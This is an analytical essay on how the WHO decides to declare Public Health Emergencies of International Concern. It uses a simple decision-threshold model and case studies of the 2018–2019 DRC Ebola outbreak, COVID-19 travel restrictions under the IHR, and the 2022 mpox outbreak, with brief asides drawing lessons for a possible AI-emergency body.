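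Declaring emergencies consistently across outbreaks is still a problem in 2026. In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) compared that year's Ebola outbreak, which the WHO declared an emergency, with a deadly hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, which it did not. They argue that geopolitics shapes such decisions, along with how a disease spreads and how it affects travel and trade.

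### How likely must the threat be?

Even a standard interpretation would not settle how probable a threat must be before the Director-General declares an emergency, and the Regulations give no figure. A simple model from decision theory shows what that threshold depends on.

Suppose that p is the probability that a suspected threat is real. If the Director-General declares an emergency and the threat is not real, the false alarm has a cost C, in lost trade, wasted effort and needless fear. If she holds back and the threat is real, the world suffers a harm H that a timely alarm would have averted, net of the cost of responding. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of holding back is p × H. Declaring is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as saying

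p > C/(C + H).

Suppose C is 5 and H is 100, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 5%. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is 4.5 from declaring and 10 from holding back, so she should declare. If the probability is 2%, the expected losses are 4.9 and 2, so she should wait.

A threshold this low means accepting many false alarms. If every declaration came at exactly the threshold, there would be 20 false alarms for each real emergency. Those 20 would cause losses of 100 in total, equal to the losses the one timely alarm would prevent. But the calculation above leaves out the damage to credibility. The public would see an organisation that was nearly always wrong, and governments might stop listening.

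Governments' trust in the WHO can enter the calculation in two ways. First, a false alarm may make governments less likely to act on the next real one. If it lowers that chance by ten percentage points, and the next real alarm could avert a harm of 100, the expected loss is 10, which raises C from 5 to 15. Second, governments may already distrust the WHO. If they would act on only half of its alarms, a declaration averts half as much harm on average, and H falls to 50.

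| Illustrative assumption | C | H | Declare above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on trust | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| A false alarm weakens the next real one | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| Governments act on only half of alarms | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Both | 15 | 50 | 23% |

The last row is uncomfortable because it implies that an organisation distrusted by governments should wait for much stronger evidence, even though the diseases are just as dangerous. Missed emergencies damage trust too. If the WHO also lost 10 units of trust by failing to warn people of a real threat, H in the second row would rise to 110 and the threshold would fall from 13% to 12%.

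Nobody can measure p, C or H precisely in the first days of an outbreak, and a body for AI emergencies would find it even harder because it would start with no past declarations to learn from. Still, the model helps explain the opposite decisions on MERS and Zika. The members of the Zika committee thought a real threat likely, and the measures they recommended were cheap and useful in any case, so a declaration was easy to justify even with a threshold well above 5%.

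Everyone agreed that MERS was real and dangerous, but it was uncertain whether the disease would begin to spread persistently between people and how much a declaration would help prevent that. A declaration might have added little in South Korea, where the government was already acting vigorously. It might have added more in Saudi Arabia, although a declaration just before the Hajj could also have done harm if other governments had responded with travel bans.

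In the model, the committee also decides only once, but a real committee can wait and meet again. Waiting eight days in July 2013 probably did little harm, because MERS was spreading slowly. But waiting for proof about Zika would have taken months, and many more women would have become pregnant in that time without knowing the risk.

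## Ebola in the DRC, 2018–2019: three refusals and a declaration

Scientists had studied Ebola for four decades by 2018, so the committee on the DRC outbreak knew far more about its virus than the MERS and Zika committees had known about theirs. It still advised against a declaration three times in eight months. The second and third times, it said a declaration would not help.

### The late declaration of 2014

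The WHO had already declared one Ebola emergency late. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, but Margaret Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August. By then nearly 1,000 people had died and the virus had reached at least three countries, according to an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2019). Internal documents later showed that WHO officials had feared the economic and social effects of a declaration on countries including Liberia and Guinea. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000.

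In 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, reviewed the WHO's performance and found the delay unjustifiable. A second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, proposed a standing emergency committee protected from political pressure. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, since the WHO was also slow to respond on the ground. After these reviews, few people expected the WHO to hesitate over Ebola again.

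### Three refusals

The DRC's health ministry notified the WHO of the new outbreak, in the eastern province of North Kivu, on 1 August 2018. The counts below for the first three meetings come from the WHO, and those for July from *Ebola Public Health Emergency of International Concern, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), a note by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control.

| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Advice and stated reason |
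|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | Do not declare "at this time"; no reason given under the three tests |
| 12 April 2019 | 1,206 | 764 | Do not declare; "no added benefit" |
| 14 June 2019 | 2,108 | 1,411 | Do not declare; temporary recommendations would not improve the response |
| 17 July 2019 | 2,522 | 1,698 | Declare; the event requires a coordinated international response |

North Kivu was a war zone. About eight major security incidents had occurred around the city of Beni in the eight weeks before the first meeting, and many people distrusted or avoided the health teams. The teams did have an experimental vaccine, which they gave to patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts. WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018) lists such difficulties and advantages without relating them to the definition of an emergency. The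 committee rated the risk of spread as low worldwide but very high within the DRC and the region, and warned that the situation would probably "deteriorate significantly" unless the response intensified. Nine neighbouring countries had already been told to prepare.

Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, objected the same day. In a statement from the O'Neill Institute (2018), which he directs, he argued that the high risk of spread already justified a declaration. The following February, *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Gostin, Phelan and colleagues, 2019) called on Tedros, the Director-General, to reconvene the committee and let states, the United Nations and aid organisations submit evidence.

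When the committee met again in April, WHO figures showed more than five times as many cases as in October (WHO, 2019). The members again saw a very high risk of regional spread. In the same list of advice, they asked for "substantial, immediate and sustained additional financial support" and said they saw no added benefit in a declaration (WHO, 2019).

In June the virus spread to Uganda, where a five-year-old boy and his grandmother died of Ebola, and the committee met within days. Its members accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary, that it might spread internationally, and that the Ugandan cases already amounted to international spread. They nevertheless concluded that it did not meet all three criteria. Their explanation, in WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), was that formal temporary recommendations would not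 improve the response. Tedros accepted the advice. *The politics of PHEIC* (2019), an editorial in the British medical journal *The Lancet*, reported that most observers were surprised.

The members had disagreed, but outsiders could not learn by how much. The journalist Helen Branswell asked whether any member had favoured a declaration. Preben Aavitsland, chairing in place of Robert Steffen, replied that the committee did not vote and had agreed on its statement collectively.

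In its June summary of the members' legal briefing, the WHO also wrote that an emergency is an event that "requires" a coordinated international response. Article 1 sets a lower bar, since the event need only "potentially require" one. The WHO restored "potentially" in its July summary. Perhaps someone merely wrote up the June meeting carelessly, but the missing word was part of the only test that the committee had found unmet.

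### "Potentially a lot to lose"

Aavitsland explained the reasoning in WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). He saw nothing to gain from a declaration and "potentially a lot to lose". He thought it would let the WHO do only two things. It could share information about the outbreak against an affected country's wishes, but the DRC and Uganda were being open. It could also issue temporary recommendations, but governments were already following its advice. The risk was that people would mistake a regional emergency for a global one. Airlines might then stop flying to the area and neighbours might close their borders, which could severely damage the DRC's economy.

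He mistakenly told reporters that states had to follow temporary recommendations, which are not legally binding. If anything, that weakens the case for declaring an emergency, because advice that states may ignore adds even less to a response that already follows it.

Other advisers to the WHO agreed with him. KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* quotes a letter to *The Lancet* from Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist writing for the WHO's advisory group on infectious hazards. Giesecke argued that a declaration would not clearly help with sharing information, adjusting response plans or carrying out recommendations. He also warned that using declarations to raise money and awareness could make the Regulations less effective outside the health sector.

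Past emergencies gave reason to fear border closures. *Provoking Barriers*, a study of the 2014 epidemic, found that close to a quarter of states had imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice, both then and during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It argues that a declaration may lead to more barriers as long as governments face no penalty for ignoring the WHO. This is plausible, but the figure alone cannot establish it, because governments can learn about an Ebola outbreak from the news, and some would close their borders whether or not the WHO declared an emergency.

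The claim that there was nothing to gain is harder to defend. The WHO needed $98 million for its response between February and July and had received $43.6 million. It had told the committee that the shortage was forcing it to scale back preparations in neighbouring countries. The members said they were "deeply disappointed" by the lack of funds. But when a reporter asked why they did not use a declaration to attract donors, Aavitsland answered that this would be a misuse, because a declaration should follow the criteria in the Regulations.

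This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Article 1 mentions neither a declaration's effect on fundraising nor its effect on airlines, yet the committee gave weight to the harm a declaration might do and ruled out one of the main ways it might help. The committee could reasonably have doubted that the money would come, since the Zika declaration had raised little, but Aavitsland gave a reason of principle rather than a prediction about consequences.

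### Does the definition leave room for consequences?

The legal objection is that the committee considered whether a declaration would be useful rather than whether the event was an emergency. Article 1 defines an emergency by the features of the event, and the usefulness of a declaration is not one of them. Under Article 48, the committee gives its views on whether the event is an emergency. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that this leaves the committee no scope to consider anything but the legal criteria.

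David Fidler, an American scholar of international law who had advised the WHO, thought that the committee's reasoning damaged the Regulations. He spoke the day after the July declaration, at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion published as *Trade, Traffic, and the Future of the International Health Regulations*. He said that states rarely give the head of an international organisation the kind of authority that the Director-General has over declarations. He argued that by refusing to declare an emergency for fear of restrictions on trade and travel, the committee and Tedros were in effect admitting that the IHR's rules against needless restrictions did not work. He described their position as a belief that a declaration would do harm "because the IHR are ineffective in regulating trade and travel measures".

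Fidler contrasted this with 2014, when critics blamed Chan for failing to use her power in time but did not focus on the procedure for deciding. In 2019, after the procedure had been followed three times, critics attacked the reasoning behind the decisions.

The committee's best defence is that advisers should consider the consequences of their advice. In July its members wrote that border closures push people towards unmonitored informal crossings, which makes the disease more likely to spread. If a declaration provokes closures, it could therefore cause some of the international spread that the Regulations exist to prevent. Experts who foresaw this would be failing the Director-General if they kept quiet because the definition didn't cover it. The Regulations give this view some support, since Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international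 traffic before making a determination.

The committee's reasoning is also hard to fit into the third test. On the ordinary meaning of Article 1, a large international response already under way is strong evidence that the event requires one. One could argue that an event does not require a coordinated response *under the Regulations* if the response is already coordinated and the WHO's recommendations would add nothing to it, but Article 1 does not contain the words "under the Regulations".

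The decision model used above for MERS and Zika shows how far the committee had moved from the definition. If a declaration would avert no harm, H is zero and the threshold C/(C + H) is 100%. No evidence about the outbreak could then justify declaring, not even a doubling of cases, which nearly happened between April and June.

Weighing the effects of a declaration may be the right way to decide whether to sound an alarm, but it is a poor way to decide whether an event meets a definition, which is how the committee presented its conclusion. The committee could have advised Tedros that the event met all three tests and warned him separately that a declaration might do more harm than good. He would then have had to defend any refusal himself. On a strict reading of Article 12, he might not have been free to refuse, because the article requires him to determine whether an emergency exists and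 does not clearly allow him to withhold the finding because it is inconvenient. Either way, governments would have known what the experts thought of the outbreak. As it was, a health minister in Rwanda or South Sudan could not tell whether the WHO had held back because the danger was limited or because it feared how other countries would react.

### Goma

On 14 July 2019 the authorities reported a case in Goma, a city of about two million people that has an international airport and borders Rwanda. The patient had left Beni on a bus with several other people and, when it broke down, continued to a health facility by motorbike. Staff confirmed the diagnosis within an hour of his arrival, and he later died. Health workers vaccinated 75 contacts. About 15,000 people crossed from Goma into Rwanda every day, and Tedros called the case a "game-changer".

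The committee met on 17 July and advised a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. Steffen, who was chairing again, gave four reasons for the change of opinion, quoted in Healio's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC a global public health emergency* (2019): the virus might spread from Goma, transmission had become intense again in Beni, the response had lasted almost a year, and attackers had killed two Ebola workers. He added that the outbreak was "still a regional emergency and by no way a global threat".

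None of these reasons clearly shows when the event began to meet legal tests it had previously failed. The Goma case made wider spread more likely, but nobody there had yet caught the virus from the man on the bus, whereas in June people had already died in a neighbouring country. In July the WHO rated the risk as very high in the DRC and the region but low worldwide, as it had in October. It also reported that transmission was about as intense as in the preceding weeks (WHO, 2019). The killings and the return to Beni strengthened the case for more outside help, but the committee had asked for that at every meeting.

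The event most likely met the definition by June 2019 at the latest, and probably by October 2018. The first committee had described a very high risk of regional spread, and Article 1 requires only a risk. It had also asked the "entire international community" to support the response, which nearly restates the third test. The case for October is weakest on the word "extraordinary", since the DRC had contained several Ebola outbreaks before. But an outbreak in an active war zone, with new cases that investigators could not link to any known patient, was hardly routine. For comparison, Tedros declared the Bundibugyo emergency of May 2026 on far fewer confirmed cases.

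Fear of travel bans persisted in July. In WHO's July *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), the members urged countries to anticipate and prevent the harmful effects of a declaration. In their temporary recommendations, they advised all states not to close borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures had "no basis in science". They could have given the same advice in June, when they had the same worry. Fidler found it hard to believe that a declaration had become both useful and safe within a month.

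It is unclear how much harm the delay did. By 10 April 2020 the outbreak had infected 3,456 people and killed 2,276, according to *Public health round-up* (2020), a news column in the WHO's *Bulletin*. Nearly three-quarters of those infections came before the declaration. Declaring sooner might not have prevented them, because vaccination and a much better organised response than in 2014 were under way throughout, and a declaration would not have stopped the violence that kept health workers from patients. The slower spread after July 2019 is equally weak evidence that the declaration worked.

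Fidler was unsure whether the episode was a one-off or a symptom of a deeper problem in the Regulations, and he thought amending them was politically impossible. Governments did amend them in 2024, but they did not change the three tests or settle whether a committee may weigh the consequences of its own advice.

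## COVID-19, 2020: recommendations that governments were free to ignore

The committee on Ebola in the DRC had held back partly for fear that a declaration would make governments close their borders. On 30 January 2020, six months after that emergency began, Tedros declared another over a new coronavirus and advised against any restriction on travel or trade. By mid-March every WHO member had adopted some kind of travel measure, but many had done little of what he had recommended.

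### A split committee

On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Chinese experts announced on television on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the Emergency Committee met by teleconference two days later. Its members disagreed about whether to advise a declaration. The Chinese authorities announced new containment measures in Wuhan that day, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again on 23 January to consider them.

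By then China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. A quarter of the cases were severe, and an early estimate suggested that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 other people. Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Singapore had also reported cases. The committee's members were still divided. Several thought it too early for a declaration "given its restrictive and binary nature", according to the WHO, and the committee asked for an intermediate level of alert. They were objecting to the form of the alert rather than to the evidence. The virus had already crossed borders, and the published statement did not explain which of the three criteria in Article 1 the outbreak did not meet.

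The committee met again on 30 January, after Tedros returned from a visit to China. In one week the number of confirmed Chinese cases had risen nearly fourteenfold to 7,711, with 170 deaths. Another 18 countries had reported 83 cases, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. This time the members agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) described the declaration as a gesture of support and appreciation for China, perhaps because the members worried it would look like a rebuke.

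The committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. It did not recommend any travel or trade restrictions based on the information then available.

### The lost month

*COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. But the panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, criticized the weeks after the declaration most harshly. Only a minority of countries started comprehensive measures in response, and the panel called February "a lost month".

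The panel gave two reasons: most governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond to it, and while they were uncertain, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. In the decision model used earlier for MERS and Zika, a declaration can raise a government's estimate of the probability that a threat is real, but it does not reduce the losses from acting on a false alarm. The government bears those losses at once and must answer for them at home.

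On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, the WHO began to call COVID-19 a pandemic. The word had no legal effect because the Regulations did not use it at the time, yet many governments took serious action only around then. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked national states of emergency in 180 countries and found that 101 of them declared one between 1 January and 12 June. Italy was the first, on 31 January, but nearly all the others followed between early March and early April. Cases were also rising steeply in March and some hospitals were filling up, so the timing does not show that the word "pandemic" prompted governments to act when the formal declaration had not.

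The panel also reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early and comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. It chose the countries to include the best, worst and median outcomes in deaths per head, which makes the contrast sharper than it would be in a random sample. The countries also differed in many ways besides how quickly they acted. But the experience of places such as New Zealand, South Korea and Viet Nam shows at least that it was possible to follow the advice of 30 January.

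Governments' failure to act on the declaration affects how much blame the committee deserves for its delay. The panel faulted the alert system as too slow for a respiratory virus, and eight days is a long time when cases are multiplying that fast. But almost six weeks passed between the declaration and 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and governments that did not act on an alarm on 30 January would probably not have acted on the same alarm on 22 January.

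Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) reported that the shortcomings the panel identified included "a failure to impose travel restrictions". This is an odd criticism of governments, since the WHO had advised them not to impose any. It is also only partly true, because many governments restricted travel in February while doing little else.

### The rules for going further than the WHO advises

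Article 43 governs these additional measures. A measure must have a scientific basis, be no more restrictive than the alternatives, and protect health at least as well as the WHO's recommendations would. It must also respect the state's own law and its other international obligations, including those on human rights. The state must consider any specific advice from the WHO, but the article does not list public opinion or media coverage as grounds for a measure. Forman and Habibi (2022) argue in *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* that a state must consider the scientific principles, the evidence and the WHO's advice together and cannot choose among them.

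A government that significantly interferes with international traffic, for instance by turning travellers away, must send the WHO its justification within 48 hours, and the WHO shares it with other states. A government that sends nothing faces no penalty. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) notes that the 2011 review of the swine flu response called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the IHR.

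Eaton and Humphreys also describe how little influence the WHO's advice could have. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, the head of disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, told a government committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left the meeting, he heard that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. He apologised to his contacts at the WHO and told them that such decisions were for national governments to make.

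Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, told Eaton and Humphreys that peer pressure and public criticism can improve compliance without sanctions. David Nabarro, a veteran of several WHO outbreak responses, was less interested in giving the organisation "more teeth". He said that the member states own the system, and that accepting penalties would mean giving some of their sovereignty to an outside body. Penalties would require governments' consent, and it is hard to see why those most likely to close their borders would agree.

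### How many governments restricted travel

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 gives a baseline for how often states follow WHO travel recommendations. The WHO had advised against general travel bans. In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) checked whether states complied. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites for the entry rules of all 196 States Parties, and wrote to embassies when the results were unclear. They found usable information on 187 states, of which 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, eight required a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one admitted foreign workers from the affected countries but not those countries' citizens.

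The bans did not match the geographic pattern of risk. Fifteen of the 35 countries in the WHO's Americas region refused entry, against one of 53 in its European region. Some measures also made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a certificate showing that a traveller was free of Ebola, but the disease can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss it until the third day of symptoms.

Rhymer and Speare probably undercounted the states that exceeded the WHO's recommendations in 2014, because they collected their data about seven months after the declaration, when some governments had already relaxed their rules. They did not check whether border officials enforced the rules, and for a quarter of the countries they relied mainly on travel or news sites. Still, their figure is close to the estimate of nearly a quarter in *Provoking Barriers*, and most of the difference may come from what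 each study counted as a barrier.

In 2020 nearly every government adopted international travel measures. Grépin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The adoption of international travel measures*, counted 11,431 such measures adopted between 31 December 2019 and the end of 2020. They started from a WHO database of government measures, recoded every entry to a common set of definitions and added measures that the database had missed.

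| Point in 2020 | Share of the WHO's 194 members |
|---|---|
| Before the declaration of 30 January | More than 60% had some travel measure |
| Before the WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March | Six members had fully closed a land, sea or air border |
| By 18 March | All had some travel measure |
| By the end of the year | About 56% had fully closed a border at some point |

Many of the early measures in the first row were temperature checks at airports, which do not usually count as significant interference with traffic. But more than 68% of the members that had acted by 30 January, or roughly two in five of all members, had gone beyond health screening. Some of those had only issued travel warnings. The data came mostly from the media because many governments did not report their measures to the WHO, so small countries may be under-represented.

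Other counts from the same spring differ because they measure different things. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites the International Organization for Migration's figure of 174 countries, territories and areas with travel restrictions by 23 March. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* gives 96 countries with border measures by 3 April. By any of these counts, such measures were widespread, in clear contrast with 2014.

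### Why they did it

Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist who worked on the 2024 dataset, had argued in *Provoking Barriers* that declarations themselves lead to barriers. The 2020 evidence supports this only in part, because governments adopted some measures before the declaration. The first in the dataset, Taiwan's measure against travellers from Wuhan, dates from the day the WHO learned of the outbreak. The WHO could not issue formal travel advice until it made the declaration, and many governments had already decided what to do by then.

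The rest of the pattern fits her argument better. Travel restrictions and quarantine became much more common in the weeks after the declaration, and an even larger increase followed the pandemic announcement of 11 March. Grépin and colleagues caution that case numbers and media coverage were rising at the same time. But they also cite a 2022 study by Worsnop and others, which found that the timing of travel measures was still associated with the pandemic announcement after controlling for both. Controlling for reported cases cannot fully account for how frightened a government was, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

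Domestic politics probably matters too. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* attributes some of the bans to it, and voters can easily see a border closure. Grépin and colleagues cite an American survey in which people generally supported travel restrictions, but less so once they understood the WHO's position. The WHO's advice may therefore influence the public somewhat even when a government ignores it.

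Almost 80% of low-income countries closed a border during 2020, compared with about 40% of high-income countries, which could test travellers on a large scale much sooner. For a ministry that cannot test or trace people, closing the border may be the only quick way to protect them.

### Did the bans break the law?

On 13 February 2020, sixteen scholars of global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of the restrictions on travel from China were illegal under the IHR (Habibi, Burci et al., 2020, *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak*). They wrote that Article 43 does not permit purely precautionary measures, and that neither the research nor the WHO supported many of these bans. Even if bans worked, governments had more effective and less restrictive options, such as screening travellers and informing the public. The Regulations also require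 respect for dignity and human rights, which rules out measures based on hostility towards Chinese people. At least two-thirds of the countries concerned had not reported their measures to the WHO.

Other lawyers disagreed. Forman and Habibi, who were both among the sixteen, summarise the replies. Caroline Foster argued that Article 43 leaves states some discretion to go beyond the WHO's recommendations, in keeping with the sovereign rights that the Regulations recognise elsewhere. Pedro Villarreal thought the obligations were so abstract that their meaning depended heavily on the circumstances. Others held that some bans were easier to justify, depending on their design and on whether the country could manage anything less restrictive.

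The failure to report is the clearest breach. The duty to report within 48 hours is precise, it applies even when a government has good reasons for the measure, and a letter is enough to meet it. There is also a strong case that bans based on a traveller's nationality were discriminatory, since a passport is poor evidence of where someone has been.

The argument about precaution is weaker. Article 43 lets states rely on the available information when evidence is insufficient, and in early February nobody had good evidence about how travel bans would affect this virus. Acting against the WHO's advice is also not a breach in itself, because that advice is not binding and Article 43 exists to let states exceed it. The Independent Panel thought that the WHO should have told countries in January to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. It would be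 strange to ask governments to take precautions in hospitals but forbid them to take any at airports, although closing a border does far more harm to other countries than wearing a mask.

Later research did not fully vindicate either side. Forman and Habibi cite an estimate that China's closure of Wuhan prevented about 77% of the cases that would otherwise have reached other countries. They also cite a review of 62 studies, which found that cutting cross-border travel had sometimes delayed outbreaks, by up to 85 days, though the evidence was weak. A delay helps only if a government uses the time to prepare, and in February 2020 most did not. The bans also hindered the response. David Heymann, who had chaired the Zika committee, told Eaton and Humphreys that travel and trade restrictions had held up protective equipment, ventilators and the experts countries needed for testing and contact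 tracing.

The WHO changed its position as the evidence came in. In July 2020 it began advising countries on how to lift restrictions carefully instead of telling them not to impose any. A year later it recommended that countries unable to cope with new variants "adopt a precautionary approach", with stricter short-term limits on travel. A ban that was hard to defend in February 2020 might therefore have been lawful in July 2021. Forman and Habibi conclude that Article 43 can guide how a state reaches its decision more than the outcome. By March 2022, thirteen of the original sixteen had written an article with Villarreal, *Travel restrictions and variants of concern: global health laws need to reflect evidence* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022).

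The 2024 amendments to the IHR strengthened the process for settling disputes over travel restrictions, according to Grépin and colleagues. Lee and Piper do not expect this to be enough (*Latest revisions to the International Health Regulations will fail to prevent future travel chaos*, 2025).

### Do travel bans discourage reporting?

The case against excess measures rests largely on a bargain that states report outbreaks early and other states do not punish them with needless restrictions. If governments impose such restrictions anyway, the next country to find a dangerous virus may not report it.

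South Africa is the usual example of a country penalized for reporting. On 25 November 2021 its scientists alerted the world to a new variant of the coronavirus, which the WHO named Omicron the next day. Within days more than 30 countries had restricted travel to and from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. The South African government complained that this was like a punishment for its skill at detecting variants. The episode shows that reporting can harm a country, but not that the prospect of harm keeps countries silent. South Africa reported the variant quickly, even though the first wave of bans nearly two years earlier had shown what might follow.

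Comparing many outbreaks provides better evidence. Governments may report an outbreak late because they do not know about it or because they do not want to disclose it, and efforts to speed up reporting have mostly assumed that they do not know. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examined the timeliness of reports between 1996 and 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness also played a part. This supports the claim, but motives are hard to observe, and countries with much to lose from trade barriers may differ from others in many ways.

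*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* comes closer to a test, because it follows a single disease, meningitis in Africa, as the incentives to report it changed. It uses the reports that 54 countries made to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Hajj in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting fell. After another large epidemic in 1996, a new international mechanism supplied vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. Meningitis outbreaks vary from year to year, so some of the change in reporting may reflect the disease itself. Still, the pattern suggests that governments respond to rewards as well as penalties. Anyone who relied on AI companies to report their own accidents would do well to reward reporting.

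Fear of travel bans probably does slow reporting, but this does not support the Ebola committee's case for holding back a declaration. In 2020 many governments acted on the news from Wuhan without waiting for the WHO. A country that expects this has a reason to hide an outbreak whether or not the Director-General would declare an emergency, so withholding the declaration does little to protect that country.

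## Mpox, 2022: a declaration over a divided committee

In July 2022 the mpox committee could not agree, with nine members opposed to declaring an emergency and six in favour, and Tedros declared one two days later. When the committee on the new coronavirus could not agree in January 2020, he had waited a week and asked it again.

### The outbreak and the June meeting

Mpox, which the WHO then called monkeypox, is a milder relative of smallpox that causes fever and a painful rash. Doctors first identified a human case in 1970. For decades nearly all patients lived in central and western Africa, where people caught the virus from wild animals and sometimes infected others in their households. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, so immunity to mpox declined after countries stopped giving the vaccine. From 2017 the virus spread between people in western Africa, and travellers occasionally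 carried it abroad.

In May 2022, doctors in Europe began finding mpox in people who had not been to Africa. *Description of the first global outbreak of mpox* (Laurenson-Schafer, Sklenovská et al., 2023) traces the first confirmed cases to a family in the United Kingdom and to patients at British sexual health services. The virus then spread from country to country, mostly through sex between men. By 29 January 2023, 110 countries had reported 85,473 confirmed cases and 89 deaths, or about one death per thousand cases. About 7% of patients needed hospital care, and people with weakened immune systems were at higher risk.

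The Emergency Committee first met on 23 June 2022, when 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases and one patient had died. Early research suggested that each infected person passed the virus to 0.8 others on average, but to more than one among men who have sex with men. An outbreak grows only while this average is above one, so the virus could apparently sustain itself in that group but not in the general population.

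The committee advised against a declaration, with eleven members opposed and three in favour, and Tedros agreed. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) shows that the members found many aspects of the outbreak unusual, thought it required "collaborative international efforts", and unanimously acknowledged its "emergency nature". With cases already in 47 countries, they came close to conceding that the outbreak met all three tests in Article 1. Lawrence Gostin, who had criticised the first Ebola refusal in 2018, said in Devex's *What is a public health emergency* that the committee would clearly have chosen an intermediate alert if the Regulations had offered one.

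The members also listed developments that should make the WHO reconsider, including faster growth in cases, significant spread to more countries, more severe illness, and more cases among children, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems.

### Nine against, six in favour

By 20 July the WHO had counted 14,533 confirmed and probable cases in 72 countries, nearly five times the June total. Five people had died, all in Africa. On 21 July, 15 of the committee's 16 members met by video with ten advisers and heard from Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Nigeria. All except Nigeria reported that 99% of their cases were among men who have sex with men.

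Only two of the developments on the June list had changed significantly: more countries had reported their first cases, and case numbers had risen in some West and Central African countries. The WHO's staff still rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe. The members could not agree on what to advise. Their main arguments, from the report that the WHO published on 23 July, were these:

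| Issue | In favour of declaring | Against declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Many patients suffered considerably, and symptoms differed from those doctors knew | The disease seemed mild |
| Trend | Cases were rising in more countries, and official counts were probably too low | No exponential growth in the 12 worst-affected countries, and early signs of decline in some |
| Groups affected | Some children and pregnant women had caught it | Nearly all patients were men who had sex with multiple male partners |
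| Stigma | Governments should address it, but it was no reason to hold back | A declaration might worsen discrimination, especially where homosexuality is a crime |
| Chance of containment | Greater awareness would make it easier to stop the virus before it became established | Measures aimed at one group could still stop it |
| Effect on the response | More political commitment, money and coordination, and fairer access to vaccines | Countries were already responding, and a declaration would create needless demand for vaccines |

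Members in favour of a declaration cited the precedent of HIV/AIDS, which had first appeared in the same community. They saw a moral duty to use every available tool, and the infections in women and children reminded them of the early HIV pandemic. Neither side argued about the precedent that a declaration would set for later outbreaks.

Both sides cited the virus's concentration in one group. Opponents of a declaration concluded that targeted work could end the outbreak without a global alarm, while Tedros concluded that the world still had a chance to stop the virus and should hurry. Both could be right about the disease. The members disagreed more about what a declaration would add and whether it would frighten people away from clinics. If patients avoid getting tested because they fear being identified, a declaration does harm and also loses some of its benefit, because health workers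 cannot trace the contacts of people they never see.

The supporters had a better answer to the three tests. They said the outbreak met all of them, while the report doesn't record the opponents arguing that it failed any particular one. The opponents' points about low severity and a stable trend could count against calling the event "extraordinary", but much of the rest of their case concerned the effects of a declaration, as in the 2019 Ebola refusals. The supporters also weighed effects, and listed money as a benefit of declaring, three years after Preben Aavitsland had called using a declaration to attract donors a misuse.

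### Why Tedros could declare anyway

Tedros announced the emergency on Saturday 23 July, when 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases. He explained his decision through the five factors Article 12 required him to consider, only one of which is the committee's advice. According to the transcript of the press conference (WHO (2022)), he said that the virus had spread rapidly to countries that had not seen it before, that the event met the three criteria, and that the committee had not reached consensus. He also said that scientific knowledge was insufficient and left "many unknowns", and that there was a clear risk of further international spread but little risk of interference with international traffic.

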